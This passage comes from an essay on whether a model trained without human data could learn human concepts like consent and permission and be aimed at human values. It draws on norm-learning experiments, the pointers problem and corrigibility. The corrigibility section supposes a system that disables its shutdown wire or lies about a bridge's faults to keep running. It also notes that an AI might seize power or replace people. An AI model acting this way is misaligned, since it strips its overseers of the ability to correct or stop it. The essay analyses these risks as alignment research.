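| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Reinforcement learner, simple network | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| Reinforcement learner, image network | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| Humans, best result on each of 25 norms | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |

Four smaller language models scored at most 4 percent. Fifty people tried two norms each, so about four people attempted each of the 25 norms. The human figure uses only the best result for each norm, so it shows that people can solve the tasks, but not how Opus 5 compares with a typical person.

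The errands were easy for the leading models. Opus 5 completed 95.7 percent of its goals in the café, and GPT-5.6 Sol rarely failed once it had been told the norm, so the hard part was working out the norm. The models learned mostly from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and hardly at all from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol's working rule was that agents had to stay away from members of other colour groups. It kept this rule through 173 moves by other agents that contradicted it without penalty, and dropped it only when its own next move earned a red X. The set-up may explain part of this, because the models' prompts included only the last ten steps and a few earlier violations. The people in the study said they had relied mainly on watching others, or about equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

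Like the newcomers in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's orchards, the models inferred too many rules. Li and colleagues broke Opus 5's final beliefs into separate rules and found that 43 percent were restrictions the norm did not contain. Training on related norms raised a small model's score on unseen norms only from zero to 13.7 percent, and the model still learned almost nothing from watching others.

The reinforcement learners are the only newcomers that learned without human text, and their results were poor even though the researchers trained a separate network on each norm for a million steps. Without penalties for violations and collisions, the simple network completed every errand, but with them it completed about one in ten. I would not read much into this, because the learners used a basic method that associates situations with rewards and cannot formulate a rule. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's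 agents also learned without human text and picked up most norms within 300 steps, but people had given them both the idea of a rule and a list of rules to choose from. Nobody seems to have shown an agent discovering norms quickly without being given either.

Consent does not appear in any of the 50 norms. One norm allows only one agent at a time in a marked zone, so an agent that leaves makes it permissible for another to enter. As in the case of the lift, the agent that leaves has not given anyone permission. Researchers could test for consent with a small change, giving each agent a zone that others may not enter and a signal that suspends the ban for one visitor. A newcomer would then have to learn that entering the same zone is permitted or forbidden depending on what its owner signalled earlier. Researchers could also leave out the signal and test whether a group develops one.

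### Would any community of agents need it?

There is some reason to expect such a signal. Singh calls consent a foundational part of autonomy, because people use it to exercise their own autonomy and recognise that of others. He connects recognising the autonomy of others with Kantian ethics, and argues that anyone an action might adversely affect should ideally agree to it first. Kant meant his principles to apply to all rational beings, not only humans. He argued that a person who borrows money on a false promise wrongs the lender, because the lender could not possibly agree to being used this way. If Kant was right, consent is an agent-general concept, and a sufficiently rational model might arrive at it without observing people.

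But both arguments are about how agents ought to treat one another. They don't show that agents would develop consent, and Singh's paper, which reports no experiments, is about software that acts on behalf of people. A more modest argument starts from what consent is useful for. Suppose crossing Ann's field saves Ben 3 points. On half of days his crossing does no harm, and on the other half he tramples seedlings worth 10 points, but only Ann knows which days are which. If the group bans crossing, nobody gains anything. If it allows crossing, Ann and Ben together lose an average of 2 points a day. If Ann can lift the ban when she chooses, they gain an average of 1.5 points a day, and Ben can share his savings to give her a reason to say yes. The argument doesn't depend on Ann and Ben being human, only on agents having protected claims and knowing better than others what harms them.

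The example also suggests why consent might be valid only under certain conditions. If Ben lies about bringing a cart, or threatens Ann with a loss of 20 points, she will say yes on days when the crossing does more damage than it is worth. A group that ignored such permissions would do better than one that honoured them. Artificial agents could therefore find something like the conditions on information and pressure useful, and perhaps one on competence if some agents were faulty or half-trained.

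They would not arrive at the human versions of these conditions. Some of the differences would be easy to correct. Specifying an age of consent in years takes 7 bits, and a model could learn from a few examples what a nod means in Sofia. The nightclub case is harder. Ben could threaten to stop buying Ann's apples or to spread lies about them, and she would lose 20 points either way. A group could not work out from the losses alone which of these threats should make her permission invalid. People answer such questions using a large body of law and custom about what they may do to one another, and no experiment with artificial agents has produced anything similar.

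### Avoiding punishment and recognising a wrong

A sceptic could object that none of these agents has the concept of a wrong, let alone of consent. In Köster and colleagues' game, eating the harmless forbidden berry earns 4 points and being punished loses 35. An agent gains on average by eating the berry whenever its chance of punishment is below about 11 percent, so the taboo matters to it only as a risk of losing points. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* distinguishes people who sincerely endorse a norm, and so find complying rewarding in itself, from those who comply only for another reason, such as fear of punishment.

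The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar point about observers. Someone who watches traffic for long enough can predict that drivers will stop at a red light, much as people predict rain from clouds. But an observer who only makes such predictions misses that drivers treat the light as a reason to stop and to criticise anyone who doesn't.

Enforcement doesn't settle the matter either. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* contrasts "I do not like your behavior" with "Your behavior is inappropriate". Only the second makes a general claim about what is permissible, and zapping another agent could express either. The paper also describes female fruit flies that copy one another's taste in males until a local tradition forms, and asks whether such conformity is enough for a norm. But much human enforcement may be no more sophisticated. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues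 that people are often friendlier to those who behave in familiar ways simply because familiar things feel pleasant. If so, humans may build their idea of a wrong on the same simple reactions, and the agents' crude beginnings don't rule out further development.

The objection about motives matters less for a world model than it first seems, because a model can represent that an act is wrong without caring, just as it can represent that a berry is poisonous to someone else. But it needs a variable for permission that is separate from its prediction of punishment, and Vinitsky and colleagues' classifiers lack one. They treat it as approval whenever an agent could have punished and didn't, so an offence that the whole group lets pass would count as permitted.

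Consent would make a good test of whether a model separates permission from punishment. Suppose one agent privately threatens another until it signals permission to take something. The rest of the group sees only the signal, so nobody punishes the taking. A model that tracks punishment would class the taking with ordinary borrowing, while a model that tracks permission would class it with theft.

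## Whether a powerful model could work out human concepts it was never shown

A powerful model might work out what a chair is, or what it means to give permission, without any data from or about humans, much as astronomers have learned a good deal about the inside of the sun without going there. It could try to calculate what sorts of creatures evolve and how they live. It might need some of the same concepts itself, because any capable mind would. Its makers will also have left traces of themselves in its training, whether they meant to or not.

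### Simulating evolution

Humans are physical objects, so a model with an exact description of the laws of physics and enormous computing power could in principle simulate beings like us. It could simulate many young planets until life evolved, then examine what the inhabitants sit on, trade and forbid. If it ran enough simulations, one would contain something very like humans, along with their concepts.

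The model would still have to work out which of the simulated species had built it. If 2ᵏ species are equally likely, singling one out takes k bits. For a trillion species, or about 2⁴⁰, that is 40 bits. More computing power cannot supply these bits, because physics alone gives no reason to prefer one species to another. They have to come from evidence about the actual makers. A piece of evidence E supplies

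log₂ [P(E | humans) / P(E)] bits,

where P(E) is the average probability of that evidence across all the species. Suppose one species in eight has three kinds of colour receptor. Learning that its makers' cameras record three colour channels then gives the model 3 bits. If one species in 32 counts in tens, a decimal display gives it another 5. Ten independent clues about as good as these would pick out humans from the trillion.

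Simulating humans in the first place is much harder than picking them out. Clues about cameras do not show which fish should survive 400 million years earlier, so the model cannot use them to steer a simulation towards humans. It has to run complete histories and check the results, and it needs about 2ᵏ histories to expect one match. Each would take a great deal of computation. Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, estimates that evolving flight alone took a trillion bird-years.

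The true k is also probably far more than 40. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 35 million single letters, and roughly half of those changes happened on the human side. Even if the model started from our common ancestor with chimpanzees, specifying the human half would take about 180 million bits. Most of the changes make no difference to how people live. But if only 300 bits' worth of them affected how people live, the model would need about 10⁹⁰ histories, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

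The model would not need to find humans to learn concepts that many species share. A few thousand simulated species could show it how often tool-users trade, or whether they usually have some way of giving permission. The sample would also show how other concepts vary with a creature's body and way of life.

All this assumes that the model knows physics, which good training data does not guarantee. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes an experiment in which the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. They hoped it would work out the law of gravity, but it came up with a different law for each system, all of them wrong. An error like that might hardly affect predictions of next week's orbits, but it could ruin a simulation spanning billions of years.

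If the method did work, it would also defeat the purpose of leaving humans out, since the model could observe detailed simulated people.

### Ideas that any limited mind might need

In his essay, Minsky argues that we could talk to extraterrestrials if they wanted to cooperate, because every mind has limited space, time and materials and will develop some of the same ideas for managing them. A mind needs the idea of a thing to keep track of what fills space, and the idea of a goal to decide how to use its time. He argues that the idea of a thing is necessary because a scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion subsets of features, so a mind that did not group features into objects would never meet the same thing twice and could not learn from experience.

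His second argument is that simple ideas have few alternatives. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow ran the first few thousand of the simplest possible computing machines. Most stopped, erased their input or got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. Any search through simple processes should therefore find counting early, and a different kind of counting only much later, if ever. As a schoolboy, Minsky had tried to invent an arithmetic with three signs instead of plus and minus, and every version broke down. He concludes that anything resembling arithmetic is either identical to it or vastly more complicated.

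Minsky suspects that objects, causes and goals are like numbers in this respect, as are utility and simple arrangements for trade. He admits that his arguments are very weak, and the evidence gets thinner as he moves away from numbers, because the machines only counted. His case for causes rests partly on English grammar, which makes us say "it" will rain even though the "it" refers to nobody, but Spanish speakers leave out the "it". Trade requires someone to trade with, so a model that had learned about a world without agents would have no use for the idea. He also accepts that the argument must fail at some point for complicated things, which can have many variations.

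Recent experiments suggest that an idea can be simple and still hard to find. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained three language models to stop recalling classic algorithms, then gave them problems that those algorithms solve. Without hints, the models reinvented 11 of the 20 algorithms at least once. These 11 were among the 12 that a programming website rated as easier, and the models found none of the six it rated as harder, which fits Minsky's argument.

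Moore's voting algorithm was the exception among the easier ones. It finds the item that makes up more than half of a list by reading the list once, keeping only one candidate and one counter. The program takes a few lines, but the three models did not find it in 384 attempts. With step-by-step hints, all three wrote it at least some of the time. A short description makes a concept easy to teach, but doesn't guarantee that a learner will find it unaided. Zhao and colleagues also warn that their training may not have removed all knowledge of the algorithms. If it didn't, the models were less able to invent algorithms than the results suggest.

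In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained small networks on 10,000 sums using the digits one to nine, in which the symbol 0 appeared only at the end of answers such as 10. None of the networks could handle zero as a number. They did much better when the researchers instead held back a digit from the middle of the range, probably because they could interpolate between its neighbours. Adding 64 examples with zero raised accuracy on problems involving zero above 60 percent, and 1,024 examples raised it above 90 percent. Networks that had first learned from English text with the arithmetic removed needed about half as many examples.

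The test is a little unfair because it combines a concept with a notation. A network could have formed some concept of nothing being left over without having learned that people write it as 0. But a model that had worked out a human concept on its own would have the same problem whenever someone used a word for that concept.

### Accidents in human values

The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Human Values Are Contingent* that much of what people care about came from accidents. Our ancestors needed to predict one another, and each could use their own brain as a rough model of anyone else's. Imagining another person's situation caused some of the same feelings, which may be why we wince when somebody drops a rock on their toe. An AI does not start with a humanlike brain, so it would have to learn about such pain from the outside. Aliens that were good at mathematics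 before they lived in large groups might have evolved loyalty in proportion to shared ancestry and never developed a general kindness.

Human values also depended on accidents of culture. Yudkowsky and Soares say the Christian belief that God made all people played an important part in ending most slavery, and suggest that it may have spread partly because it led Christians to send out missionaries. An observer who had watched only apes on the savannah would have had to predict how such arguments would unfold to predict modern values. This example seems weaker than the one about empathy. The Stoics in Greece and the Mohists in China taught concern for all people centuries before Christianity, so the idea may be less of a fluke, although neither school ended slavery.

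Minsky allowed for accidents, but thought they settle only the fine details of how minds evolve. Kindness might be a fine detail to someone writing a message to aliens, but it matters much more to anyone who has to live alongside the mind.

The two arguments are compatible, because Minsky explains which ideas a mind will use, while Yudkowsky and Soares explain what it will want. A model could represent kindness without being kind, if it had some way of learning that humans are kind. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they would be sad, but not shocked, if only about 1 percent of alien species cared about outsiders. On that figure, specifying the accident that humans do takes less than 7 bits. Specifying forty-five independent accidents, each equally unlikely, would take about 300 bits, the amount that would put humans out of reach of a simulated search.

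### Traces of the makers

The clues about cameras and decimal displays are examples of leakage, meaning human information that gets into training by accident. Computers contain a great deal of it. Unix-like operating systems, which run most of the world's servers, record whether each file's owner, the owner's group and everyone else may read, change or run it, and the owner can change these settings. An agent that learned to use such a system would encounter ownership and the power to give permission, which are both parts of consent. But the computer enforces the settings, so a forbidden action fails. In the notation used earlier for the borrowed bicycle, the owner changes both T, what will happen, and w, what is allowed. The agent might reasonably conclude that permission is just whatever makes an action possible.

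Human-written code reveals more, because programmers choose names and break up long functions so that colleagues can follow the code. Training data that includes such code is not free of human data, even if it describes only physics.

Language models trained on old texts show how hard it is to keep information out of training data. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model they trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from before 1931. They filtered out documents that seemed to be newer, but the model still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, this can happen when an old book has a newer preface or footnotes, or when a library catalogue gives the wrong date.

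Information can also leak in through grading. Levine and colleagues trained the model to follow instructions by having a modern AI, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge its answers. After this training, a smaller version of the model wrote in listicles, the numbered lists common on the web. Each choice between two answers passes at most one bit from the judge to the model, so 100,000 choices could pass up to 100,000 bits, a thousand times as many as the definition of a seat required. Human graders would leak information in the same way.

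In *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), researchers asked models about 2,344 historical events and treated a correct answer about anything after the cutoff date as a possible sign of leakage. Builders of a model without human data could run similar tests, for example by checking whether it predicts the shape of a hand better than its official training data would allow.

A trace helps the model only if the model recognises that somebody left it. Wolfram points out in *Showing Off to the Universe* that an elaborate pattern would not prove our intelligence to aliens, because natural systems that follow simple rules produce equally elaborate patterns. A model that had never encountered anyone who makes things might treat decimal numbers and right angles as ordinary regularities of its world.

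### Reconstructing what the data left out

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, found that language models could sometimes piece scattered clues together. They trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving the distance from a city identified only by a code, such as "City 50337", to other cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. Then they asked which city it was, without showing the model the statements again or letting it reason in writing. Averaged over five cities, including Paris and Lagos, the model gave the right name 56 percent of the time. It could also often pick out a typical local food.

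This is impressive, but GPT-3.5 already had the concept of Paris and only had to identify which city fitted the distances. If it was choosing among 4,096 cities, that took 12 bits of information. In another task, the model learned functions from pairs of inputs and outputs and could then write them as code, including some with unusual numbers, such as x + 883. Some of these functions may have been new to it, although they were built from familiar parts. It did much worse when the examples came from two functions and neither was named in the data.

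Later studies mostly found the same kind of identification. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), models trained to choose risky options could afterwards describe themselves as risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to behave in general as if it came from that century. A few bird names were enough because the model had already been trained on a great deal of text from the period.

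Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, studied discovery more directly, in materials science and genomics. They varied the share of facts that models saw exactly once in training, and models with a larger share made more discoveries. The benefit could carry over to another science if the models also had data from that science. A model without human data would lack the equivalent data about people.

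Models trained on old texts offer a harder test, because they lack later concepts except where newer material has leaked into their training data. 张 describes one that the independent researcher Michael Hla built from texts written before 1900. When Hla described the photoelectric effect, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. It did not develop the idea, and it failed most of the time. Levine and colleagues gave their 1930 model examples of programs in Python, a modern programming language. The programs it then got right were all single lines or small changes to the examples, such as turning an encoder into a decoder by replacing a plus sign with a minus.

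DonanımHaber's *Geçmişten gelen yapay zeka* reports on a model whose training texts end in 1875, the year before Bell patented the telephone. Asked about a "telephone", the model sometimes described a secret diplomatic device and sometimes a mysterious instrument that governments used to communicate. It may have inferred the link to communication from the word's Greek roots, which mean "far" and "voice". It could not have learned from its texts that people would use telephones to order dinner.

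These are small models, and stronger ones can do more. Zahavy argued in *LLMs can't jump* (January 2026) that language models are structurally incapable of inventing new premises, as Einstein did for general relativity. In May, an AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. 张 reports that Mullainathan considers this real conceptual progress because the AI introduced small new abstractions, although it also drew on ideas already in the literature. That counts against Zahavy's strongest claim.

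The ability to invent mathematical abstractions is weaker evidence than it might seem that a model could work out human concepts. A mathematician, human or artificial, can tell that a new abstraction is useful because the proof works. A model could not get similar confirmation from physics that beanbags belong in the same category as bar stools.

### Bronze dodecahedra and the Pioneer arrow

Archaeologists have a large advantage over such a model because they have the same kind of body and many of the same needs as the people they study. They can usually recognise a needle or an oven. But they have never settled the purpose of the Roman dodecahedra, more than a hundred of which survive. These are hollow bronze objects with twelve faces, a round hole in each face and a knob at every corner. No known Roman text mentions them. Scholars' proposals include candle holders, surveying instruments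 and religious objects. A picture of a Roman using a dodecahedron might settle the question, but more precise measurements of the bronze would probably not help.

Messages to extraterrestrials raise the same difficulty from the sender's side. In 1972, NASA launched Pioneer 10 with a plaque that included a diagram of the solar system, on which an arrow marks the spacecraft's path from the third planet. The art historian Ernst Gombrich pointed out that understanding the arrow depends on familiarity with archery. People read it as pointing somewhere because arrows fly head first, but beings who had never used a bow might see only a line with extra strokes at one end.

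The finders could perhaps work out which way the spacecraft had travelled without the arrowhead. The line joins a planet to a drawing of the spacecraft, and they would have the spacecraft itself in front of them, far from our planets. The man on the plaque also has one hand raised in greeting. The finders might deduce how his elbow bends, but nothing else on the plaque would help them see that the gesture is friendly.

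### What each route could supply

Suppose a model could simulate thousands of species but not 10⁹⁰ histories. It might then get roughly the following from each source.

| Kind of concept | Simulated species | Needs of any limited mind | Traces of the makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies and senses (seat, red) | How such concepts vary with the body | Little beyond objects and supports | Many of the missing measurements |
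| Made objects (furniture) | A range of possible uses | The general idea of a tool | Shapes and sizes, but seldom the use |
| Preference | The concept, and common wants such as food | The concept of a goal | What the builders chose to reward |
| Harm | Damage, and perhaps something like pain | A setback to a goal | Very little |
| Social practice (consent, money) | Perhaps permission and exchange in general | Exchange, if there are other agents | Fragments, such as file ownership |
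| Reflective ("easy to understand") | What other minds find hard, if the simulation is detailed | A measure of its own effort | How much code a programmer can follow |

The entry for a model's own effort goes against Yudkowsky's suggestion that an AI might have nothing like effort. Minsky expected even very advanced aliens to keep track of the time and space their thinking uses, and a model with a limited budget would have the same reason to do so. That would give it a concept of what is easy for itself, but not of what is easy for people.

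Combining traces of the makers with simulated species would work best for concepts based on the body. Simulations could show how the design of a seat depends on the sitter's legs, and a few leaked measurements could supply the dimensions of human legs. The combination would help much less with social practices. Even ten thousand simulated societies would not show what a raised hand means at a London auction, though a minute of video from the saleroom probably would.

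## Whether such a model could be aimed at what humans want

A model trained without human data might design an excellent bridge. Whether its builders could also get it to pursue what the people crossing the bridge want depends on a short argument:

1. Builders can aim a system at something only if the system represents that thing.
2. A model trained without human data does not represent what humans want.
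3. So builders cannot aim such a model at what humans want until they have shown it humans.

The second premise looks mostly right so far. A model that had observed animals or artificial agents could have a general concept of preference and a concept close to that of bodily damage, but it would know little about what people in particular want and even less about what they owe one another.

The first premise is plausible if "aiming" a model at what people want means getting it to keep pursuing that in situations nobody planned for. In a looser sense, a smoke alarm is aimed at protecting sleeping people, although nothing in it represents people, sleep or danger. Its designers found a physical quantity that usually goes along with danger and built a device that responds to it. The alarm fails when smoke and danger don't occur together, as when toast burns or a faulty boiler gives off carbon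 monoxide without smoke. Builders could give a powerful model a much more elaborate stand-in for what people want, stated entirely in physical terms. But the more ways a system can act, the more chances there are for the stand-in to differ from what people want, and its builders can't foresee them all. To keep pursuing what people want in situations nobody planned for, the system needs a variable that still tracks it there.

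### The pointers problem

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) describes a difficulty that would remain even if the model had observed people. People want things to be true of the world, but they pick out those things using concepts in their own world models, and an AI's model may contain no matching concepts.

Suppose a woman's brother went missing ten years ago. She wants him to be living happily somewhere, and she wants this to be so, whether or not she ever finds out. His happiness is a latent variable in her model, since she infers it, or fails to, from other things. Let Z stand for all the latent variables in her model and u(Z) for how good she considers each state of them. She tries to choose the action a with the highest value of

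E_H[u(Z) | a],

where E_H is the expectation according to her own model. An AI has different latent variables, Y, and probably makes better predictions. To use those predictions on her behalf, it needs a function f that translates its variables into hers, so that it can choose the action with the highest value of

E_A[u(f(Y)) | a].

The pointers problem is to find f, and to say what would make one f correct and another mistaken.

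For trees, the translation f is probably simple. An observer can learn a good deal about other trees by examining one, so any capable predictor that had seen enough trees would learn the pattern. The natural latents theorem gives conditions under which such a translation must exist.

For ghosts, there is no f. If the woman also wants her grandmother's ghost to be content, an AI that adopted her world model would work on behalf of something that doesn't exist, and would share her other mistakes. An AI that kept its own model would have nothing to put into that part of u. Wentworth has no solution to this, and more human data would not provide one, because the error is in her model, which the AI's builders don't get to choose.

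Permission is a different case. When a man lets his neighbour borrow his bicycle, his permission is a real fact, and a model that knew enough about people could infer it. A model trained without human data has no variables from which to compute it. The pointers problem has an extra stage for such a model, because somebody has to add the missing variables to Y before anyone can look for f.

Asking people to rate outcomes may not avoid these problems, because the raters can miss important details. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that seldom makes the news. Unless the AI already considers the genocide worth pointing out, he probably won't notice it. If a few pictures include mass graves, nearly always in news broadcasts, the AI may learn only that he dislikes seeing them on the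 news. A model without human data would be especially prone to this mistake, because it would have little idea which details to show.

If people ranked the AI's possible actions instead of the results, they would have to predict the results themselves. Some actions might not fit into their world models, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a medieval farmer's. The AI also could not learn everything people want from what they do. Most people would rather that strangers on the other side of the world were happy, but if nothing they do affects those strangers, their choices don't reveal that preference.

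### Aiming by description

In 1846, the astronomer Johann Galle found Neptune within about a degree of the position Urbain Le Verrier had calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Nobody had knowingly observed the planet before. The two men could aim a telescope at it even though they knew hardly anything about it except its effect on Uranus.

Builders could try something similar by specifying the target as "whatever the makers of this system want". This counts against the first premise as it stands, because a system could represent the target by description without representing any particular human want. The description is also short, perhaps 40 bits if the model already had variables for itself, for making and for wanting, at 10 bits each. But Galle already had the concept of a planet, whereas a model that had learned only simulated physics would have no concept of a maker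 or a want, so it could not use the description.

If a model had observed other agents, its builders might be able to train it toward this target without human data. They could put it in simulated worlds where an artificial agent had started it up, reward it for giving that agent what it wanted, and vary the agent between worlds. If the model learned the general rule, that rule would also cover its real makers. Nobody seems to have tried this with the aim of transferring the result to people.

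The word "makers" would be ambiguous. It could mean the engineers who wrote the system's code, the company that employed them, the investors who paid for the computers, or the evolutionary process that produced all of these people. A lawyer would see at once which of these the builders meant, because she knows how people usually talk about responsibility for a product. The system could rely only on its experience of simulated makers.

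"Want" is no easier to specify, because behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish a person's preferences from her mistakes. The system could also satisfy the description by changing what its makers want.

If the builders solved these problems, the system would have the right target but almost no information about what humans want, so it would have a strong reason to find out. The third line of the argument therefore needs a small correction. Builders could aim a model at what humans want before showing it any humans, but the model could not do much to pursue that target until it had observed some. By then, it might be choosing for itself what to observe about its makers.

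### Corrigibility

Another response is to aim the AI at something simpler than what humans want, such as corrigibility. A *corrigible* AI lets people correct it or shut it down, even if its own goals are slightly wrong. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth considers what would happen if human concepts could not be translated into an AI's terms. Builders could not give the AI human values, or rely on it to follow instructions as people meant them. Even if it cared about keeping humans around, it would use its own concept of a human, and might replace people with something that fitted that concept but needed fewer resources. One of the few hopes he attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky is that corrigibility might be such a natural concept that even a very alien AI could represent it.

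This hope of Yudkowsky's is in tension with his view that corrigibility is one of the heavily reflective concepts, which he expects an AI to be least likely to share. Both could be true if corrigibility has a simple core and a complicated boundary, as it seems to.

The core could be almost entirely physical. "Stop when the voltage on this wire falls to zero" needs one variable and one threshold, or about 20 bits, and a model that had never observed a person could represent it perfectly. But a system that followed only this rule might disconnect the wire from the switch so that the voltage never fell. Its builders would want to add a rule against interfering with whether the voltage falls. A causal model could compute what would have happened to the voltage if the system had done nothing, and definitions of harm use the same kind of comparison.

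Nearly everything a useful system does affects whether somebody switches it off. Its operator will probably leave it running if it designs a good bridge, and she will also leave it running if it lies about the bridge's faults. The builders want to allow the first kind of influence and forbid the second, but physics alone doesn't provide a way to tell them apart. Much the same distinction decides whether consent is valid: a person can validly agree to a fair offer, but not because of a lie or a threat. The 20-bit core therefore comes with a boundary between allowed and forbidden influence that depends on human practice.

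How much the boundary matters depends on how exact the concept has to be. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that builders need much less precision here than they would to specify human values. A system that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to seize power can have imperfect goals, as long as it turns down the opportunities it actually meets. He compares it to an image classifier, which can be reliable enough for everyday use even though it misclassifies carefully altered pictures that would never fool a person. He accepts that a system pursuing goals about the distant future as hard as it can would probably ruin the world if those goals were even slightly off.

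Carlsmith's argument fits a model without human concepts fairly well, because he expects even today's systems to have strange motives and requires only that those motives produce safe behaviour. But he also mentions the standard worry that a system forbidden one route to its goal will take the nearest route that isn't forbidden. A ban stated in terms of wires and voltages leaves many routes open. A model that knew nothing about people could not plan to deceive its operator, which is a real protection, but it might still find by trial and error that certain outputs keep the voltage up. Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that are smarter than humans and have alien motives to turn down chances to gain power.

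### How much would the model need to be shown?

The obvious way around the second premise is to train the model without human data first, then add human data. Whether a modest amount would be enough depends largely on how briefly human concepts can be described using concepts the model already has.

Wentworth is fairly optimistic about this for AI in general. He saw a 10 to 20 percent chance that Yudkowsky is basically right that an AI's concepts will be alien to ours where it matters. If so, he wrote, a 99 percent chance of catastrophe would seem reasonable to him. In an earlier discussion, he was at least 85 percent confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions, up from about 70 percent. He was less sure that human values themselves are, mainly because they vary so much between distant cultures.

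These odds don't carry over directly to a model trained without human data, because the case for optimism is strongest for systems that have to predict people. *Best arguments against the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis applying to human values?*, a question posted to an online forum, argues that "betrayal" and "fairness" would be as useful as "tree" to a model that has to predict the whole internet, since so much of what people write depends on them. A model trained without human data doesn't have this reason to learn them. The odds are better evidence about what would happen after human data was added, because a concept that helps to predict people should be relatively easy to learn once there are people to predict.

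Human values might also be easier to learn than a list of them suggests. Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people's values are connected, so an observer who knows a few of them can infer many others. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. He inferred this from the fact that the cousin presumably wants to stay healthy, without ever watching him avoid scorpions.

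De Font-Reaulx's formula says that the value of an outcome o to a person is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ).

Here r(o) is how much she values o for its own sake, and Impact(o, xᵢ) is how much she believes o changes the expected value of another outcome xᵢ. In his example, Miriam gets vaccinated against flu. Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to her, not having it is worth 0, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 15 percent to 5 percent. The impact is −5 − (−15) = 10. If the injection itself is worth −2 to her, being vaccinated is worth 8. An observer that knew how she felt about flu and needles, and what she believed about the vaccine, could predict this without ever seeing her visit a clinic.

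The reason Miriam values the vaccine also matters. A system that had recorded only that she likes being vaccinated might keep arranging her injections after the flu had died out.

By a rough calculation, this structure could greatly reduce how many examples would be enough to learn a person's values. Suppose a person has 1,000 basic values, and each takes 20 bits to pick out the right variable from about a million and 5 bits to give its strength. Specifying them all would take 25,000 bits, while specifying the value of a million outcomes separately, at 5 bits each, would take 5 million. By the learning bound in the first section, with both error settings at 1 percent, about 1.7 million examples would be enough for the shorter description, compared with nearly 350 million for the longer one.

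A model trained on physics and biology would already know what vaccines do, but to use the formula it would also have to learn what Miriam believes, because the probabilities in the formula are hers. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do for a man who smokes only because he wrongly thinks smoking is harmless.

The figure of 1,000 is also a guess, and much depends on it. De Font-Reaulx offers an argument but no experiment. He cites evidence from neuroscience that brains calculate expected value, which supports the idea that values are connected but doesn't show how many of them are basic. His own list of things people care about includes freedom of speech, the preservation of the tiger and Liverpool scoring a goal. A model that had observed only animals could probably predict the cousin's view of the scorpion, but it would have no variable for free speech or Liverpool. The 25,000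 bits would not cover the information needed to teach it those concepts.

### What blind people know about colour

People who have been blind from birth provide some evidence on how well a learner can pick up a concept late, from other people's descriptions, without the experience the concept is based on. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier studies as finding that such people represent colour concepts much as sighted people do.

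The psychologist Marina Bedny and her colleagues found that blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But the two groups reasoned alike about how colour works. Both thought that two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to be the same colour than two cars were, and they gave similar explanations. Blind people seem to learn the general theory of colour from conversation better than they learn the colours of particular things.

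This is encouraging for late learning, but blind adults lack one part of human experience, while a model trained without human data would lack nearly all of it. Blind adults have human brains and four other senses, and they have spent their lives among people who talk about colour.

Language models lack more. Xu and colleagues compared four of them with people on about 4,400 words, using ratings from two large surveys. For each word, people had rated general qualities, such as how exciting the thing is or how easy it is to picture, and how much they experience it through each sense and through actions with different parts of the body. The researchers gave the models the same instructions, then checked whether each model agreed with individual people less well than people agreed with one another.

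| Kind of rating | Comparisons where the model did not fall clearly short |
|---|---|
| General (seven scales, four models) | 16 of 28 |
| Senses (six scales, four models) | 4 of 24 |
| Actions (five scales, four models) | 2 of 20 |

All six successes on the senses and actions came from GPT-4, one of the two models that had also trained on images. Among the four models, those with visual training were closer to people on scales related to vision. These models are old, and larger models match people better on ratings of this kind. But when models list associations for a word, those associations still draw on the senses less than people's do.

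Text therefore seems to convey how people feel about things more easily than what it is like to handle them. This could suit a model trained without human data. Such a model would already understand weight, shape and movement in detail, and body measurements are easy to add, so it would mostly lack what text conveys best. But the models in the comparison had learned from enormous amounts of text. Xu and colleagues estimate that GPT-3's training text is equivalent to 20,000 years of human reading, so their results don't show that a small amount of text, added late, would be enough.

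### Goals that form before the human data arrives

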